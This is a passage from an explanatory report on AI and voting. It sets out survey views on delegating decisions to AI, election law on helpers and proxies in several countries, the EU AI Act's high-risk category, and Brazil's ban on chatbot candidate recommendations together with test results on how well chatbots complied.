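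In other answers, some respondents were open to delegating to AI. More than a third (36.6%) agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. About 31% were comfortable with having AI write their arguments, 27% with having it represent those arguments, and 10% with sending it to a meeting in their place. One third would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than attend a longer meeting in person. People seem to mind delegation less when it concerns a specific task, or when the alternative is an elected representative or a long meeting.

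Only 8.4% of respondents wanted another human to decide for them, although nearly all respondents live under governments that do this. The low figure for AI may therefore partly reflect a dislike of delegation in general. But 65.8% also objected to AI in particular, saying it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. A common reason was that humans are the ones affected by the decision.

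That objection applies less to Schneier and Sanders's proxy, which is supposed to express the view of an affected person. Respondents may have taken "an AI deciding on your behalf" to mean either such a proxy or a single system that governs everyone. The survey also didn't offer them a proxy that votes on the easy items and asks the voter about the rest, so it can't show how many people would accept one.

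## What election law says about help and substitution

An AI proxy that voted in a German federal election would break the law even if it predicted its owner's choice perfectly. Under section 14 of Germany's Federal Elections Act, each person may vote only once and must do so personally, and nobody may vote as someone else's proxy. The official English version, the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Federal Elections Act* (1993), includes amendments up to March 2024. (The Bundeswahlleiterin is the official in charge of federal elections.)

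### Help for people who cannot cast a ballot alone

The same section lets voters who cannot read, or whose disability prevents them from casting their vote, ask another person for help. The helper may give only "practical assistance" (*technische Hilfe* in German) in communicating a decision that the voter has already made and expressed. Help is unlawful if the helper abuses their influence, has a conflict of interest, or "replaces or alters the self-determined development of opinion or decision". Helpers must also keep the vote secret.

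This wording protects how a voter forms an opinion as well as the final choice, which is close to the idea of citizen judgement. A helper who talked a blind voter into changing her mind in the booth could therefore break the rule, even if the voter then announced the new choice herself.

American federal law concentrates on who may help a voter. Under Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act, printed in govinfo's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, voters who need help because they are blind, disabled or unable to read or write may choose who helps them. They may not choose their employer, a union official or anyone acting as an agent for either, all of whom could punish them for how they vote.

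Section 208 does not say how the helper should behave, but states have added rules on this. In Virginia, the helper must agree to mark the ballot as the voter instructs, not to try to influence the voter and never to reveal the vote, according to the City of Norfolk's *Assistance in Voting*. In Texas, helpers must normally read the voter the entire ballot, which stops them from steering the voter by leaving out a contest.

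These rules apply to the minority of voters who need help casting a vote. They don't restrict what a friend, a newspaper or a chatbot may tell any voter beforehand. The law is strictest about influence when another person marks the ballot, probably because a voter who can't see the ballot can't easily check what the helper did.

### Human proxies in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

Other democracies allow one person to vote on another's behalf. In UK parliamentary elections, a voter who can't get to the polling station can appoint a proxy, who must also be eligible to vote. Since 2023, a proxy has been able to act for at most four people, and no more than two of them may be ordinary voters living in the UK. The rest must be overseas voters, members of the armed forces or others with similar postings.

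Dutch voters can appoint a proxy by signing the back of their polling card, without giving a reason. The proxy must also be a voter, may act for at most two others, and must cast those votes at the same time as their own. Dutch law also makes it an offence to go around collecting other people's polling cards.

In the Dutch system of proxy voting, voters normally tell the proxy whom to vote for, but no official checks whether the proxy obeys. A voter who told her sister "you choose, you follow this more than I do" would have handed over the judgement as well as the task of casting the vote, and officials would probably never know. Election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have repeatedly criticised the system, partly because the proxy learns how someone else votes.

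These systems show that delegation is compatible with democratic elections, at least on a small scale. They don't allow an AI proxy, because software is not an eligible voter. The caps, which prevent a dishonest or mistaken proxy from misusing more than a few votes, would also be hard to apply to AI. If every citizen had a separate AI agent, each agent would act for one person and easily meet a limit of two or four. But agents running on the same model can share its mistakes, so a meaningful cap would have to apply to the model or the company behind it.

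### Asking for advice at home

If Joan, the Oakland tenant, asks a chatbot at home how to vote and it gives her a complete list, she breaks no American election law, and a German voter who did the same would break no German one. Neither country requires voters to have reasons for their choices, so they may follow a priest, a party, a coin toss or a chatbot. This is the clearest of the cases, although the company that supplies the advice may have duties of its own.

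Postal voting makes advice at home more important. According to the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Postal ballot*, about 18.5 million Germans voted by post in 2025, or 37% of all voters. The Federal Elections Act forbids anyone to influence voters by "word, sound, writing or image" in or around a polling station during polling hours. This ban doesn't apply at home, where a voter can ask a chatbot about each line of the ballot and mark it immediately.

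### Reading the list in the polling booth

A voter who copies a chatbot's list of candidates onto paper and takes it into the booth is doing what voters have long done with newspaper endorsements and sample ballots. Brazil even encourages voters to bring a note on paper with their candidates' numbers, which they must type into the voting machine.

Rules on phones at polling places vary. Brazil bans them from the booth. Texas forbids voters to use them within 100 feet of the voting machines but allows written notes, so a voter may be able to consult the same recommendations on paper but not on a screen. Germany bans photography and filming in the booth, so a voter can't photograph the ballot and ask a chatbot what to mark, but it has no general ban on looking at a phone. These rules mainly protect secrecy, since a photograph could prove to a vote buyer or a bullying husband how someone voted.

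A live conversation with a chatbot in a German voting booth is harder to classify. The ban on influencing voters at polling stations was written with campaigners in mind, and a voter who opens an app has invited the influence herself. But a chatbot that argued for a party there would do what the ban is meant to prevent. No court seems to have ruled on this.

For a voter with a disability, the chatbot might also be the helper. Software that reads the ballot aloud is probably just a tool, like the templates that German associations of the blind produce for ballot papers. Software that suggests a choice does something a human helper is not allowed to do. However, section 14 and section 208 both refer to a helper as a "person", and it is unclear whether a court would apply the limits on helpers to a machine. It is also unclear whether the American exclusion of employers covers an assistant that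 an employer supplies. If Joan were blind and used an assistant on her work account, her employer might be able to read the conversation. The law bars a human agent of her employer from helping her vote, but Congress wrote that rule in 1982, long before employers could supply such an assistant.

### Letting an agent complete the ballot

German law is clearest about an agent that chooses and marks a postal ballot without consulting the voter, because the voter has then not voted personally. The voter, or the person helping, must also affirm in lieu of an oath that the ballot was marked personally or according to the voter's declared intent. Making a false affirmation is a crime, and officials reject a postal vote if the affirmation is unsigned.

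A signed declaration that a voter marked her own ballot doesn't show who made the choices. A voter who copied an AI's list by hand without reading it could truthfully sign. If a robot arm had marked the same list for her, she might not be able to, though she would have used equally little judgement in both cases. The law regulates the act of voting, which can be defined and sometimes proved, but offers no way to examine how much thought came before it.

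If a voter dictates every choice and software only fills in the boxes, this looks much more like using a pen than appointing a proxy, particularly if she checks the result. An agent that proposes a completed ballot and asks her to approve it with one click falls between the two. Her approval is a declaration of intent, but the agent may have formed the opinion before she gives it. No German authority seems to have said whether this counts as help or substitution.

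Some US states let certain voters, such as those with disabilities or serving overseas, mark a ballot on their own computer. Some must then print and post it, but more than half of the states let at least some people, mainly military and overseas voters, return a ballot by email, fax or an online portal. An AI agent that can control a web browser could fill in such a ballot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Automated Ballot*, an unsigned report from SVCAF, found no federal or state law that authorises, regulates or contemplates an AI tool marking an official ballot by itself. States still have general rules on who may mark and sign a ballot, so the practice isn't legal by default, and a court would have to apply rules written for human helpers.

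Estonia, which has long offered online voting in national elections, requires people to vote for themselves. To vote for its owner, an AI agent would need the owner's digital identity and secret codes, and the election system couldn't easily distinguish codes entered by the agent from codes entered by the owner. Estonians can vote again during the voting period, and only the last vote counts. This rule is meant to protect people who voted under pressure, but it would also let a voter undo an agent's mistake if she noticed it in time.

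### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act places duties mainly on those who build and deploy AI systems. It lists as high-risk those systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. This category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's leaflet deliveries. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

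Whether a general chatbot belongs in this category depends largely on the word "intended". Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documents. A company that sells a general assistant and tells it not to recommend parties can argue that voting advice is not its purpose, even if the assistant gives such advice when users press it. This argument is probably right on a literal reading, but the Dutch data protection authority wants systems that give voting advice to meet the high-risk standards. Its view has a practical basis, since the effect on a voter is the same whatever the company intended. The authority's view is not a court ruling, however, and the question remains unsettled.

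A website built to recommend parties has a much weaker defence against being classed as high-risk. If its creator uses a general model to do this, they can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the resulting duties. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Matching someone's political opinions to parties probably counts as profiling. A chatbot that only explains a voter guide is a closer case, because its maker can say it is meant to inform voters, not influence them.

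The Act probably does not apply to traditional voting advice applications. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the Wahl-O-Mat's matching formula. The Act could therefore impose fewer duties on a questionnaire used millions of times than on a small chatbot doing the same job. There is some reason for this difference, since anyone can inspect the questionnaire's formula.

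The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list, including elections, so they will not be in force for the French presidential election in spring 2027. The Act's ban on seriously harmful manipulation already applies, but it targets techniques that deceive people or impair their ability to decide, and an ordinary recommendation would rarely be covered.

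### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil went further before its October 2026 general election. In January, the head of its electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), warned that chatbots could lead to "contamination" of the vote, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). In March the court adopted *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which forbids companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even when the user asks. They also may not express opinions or favour anyone indirectly. The ban applies to the companies, so a voter who asks for a recommendation does not break it.

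German law lets a voter take any advice as long as she casts the vote herself. But in Brazil, a chatbot may explain the issues and yet probably may not tell a voter which candidates best match her stated views, since that would mean suggesting or prioritising some of them.

The ban did not have the intended effect at first. *Boca de IA* (2026), by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, compared answers from seven chatbots before and after the ban. The institute asked each question, such as "who is the best candidate for president?", in a new conversation on a fresh account.

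| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | Answers that ranked candidates, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The higher average is entirely due to Meta AI, which had blocked election questions in March and then moved to a new model. Without Meta AI, the average falls slightly, from 77% to 74%. Each chatbot answered only about a dozen questions per round, so one different answer moves its score by eight or nine points. The safest conclusion is that the ban had changed little after two months.

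A later round in July covered the races for governor in all 26 states and the Federal District as well as the presidency. Alves (2026), in *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*, reports that 90% of answers ranked candidates, including 93% of those about governors and 81% of those about the presidency. Part of the rise since May comes from the larger share of questions about governors, and with May's mix the figure would have been about 86%.

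These percentages also depend on a broad definition of ranking. Because there was no settled case law, ITS Rio counted rankings by any criterion. In July this included naming the poll favourite or picking out a few candidates without explaining why. Grok, for example, did not recommend anyone for governor of Ceará but began with the candidate it called the "strongest" in the polls. A voter could take this as a hint or as ordinary election news. A court might well read the ban more narrowly, in which case many of these answers would be lawful.

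The order of names poses the same difficulty. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports on a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian research institution, in which chatbots avoided recommending a candidate. But when they mentioned both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, they named Lula first 98.7% of the time. Caparroz cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. Someone has to come first, and Lula was the incumbent. If the Californian evidence on ballot order is a guide, the effect on a presidential race is probably small, but it could matter more in contests between little-known candidates. Chatbots could avoid the problem by shuffling the names.

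Some answers in the July test did comply. When asked for the best candidate for governor of Pernambuco, DeepSeek named nobody and suggested comparing the candidates' proposals, records, alliances and priorities. This leaves the judgement entirely to the voter, along with nearly all the work of comparing candidates. A chatbot that listed all the candidates in random order, with each one's record on the issues she chose, would help her more and might still be lawful.

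The resolution requires internet companies to prepare plans for complying with the election rules. Eleven platforms had filed plans by September, and *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that these included ways to avoid recommending a vote. Enforcement is less settled, and *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) describes new interpretations and difficulties as the courts apply the AI rules. One case against Meta's Brazilian company, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (TSE, 2026), concerned its AI tool and its treatment of a coalition's posts and advertisements. The court issued 17 urgent orders, backed by daily fines and in force until the end of the second round. The judge in charge later found that the company had complied only partly and late.

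The court also runs its own chatbot, ChatVote, which answers questions about polling places, biometric registration, the election calendar and how to justify not voting, since voting is compulsory for most Brazilians. These questions have official answers, which the court itself decides. In October the court offered ChatVote to regional electoral courts for their websites, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026).
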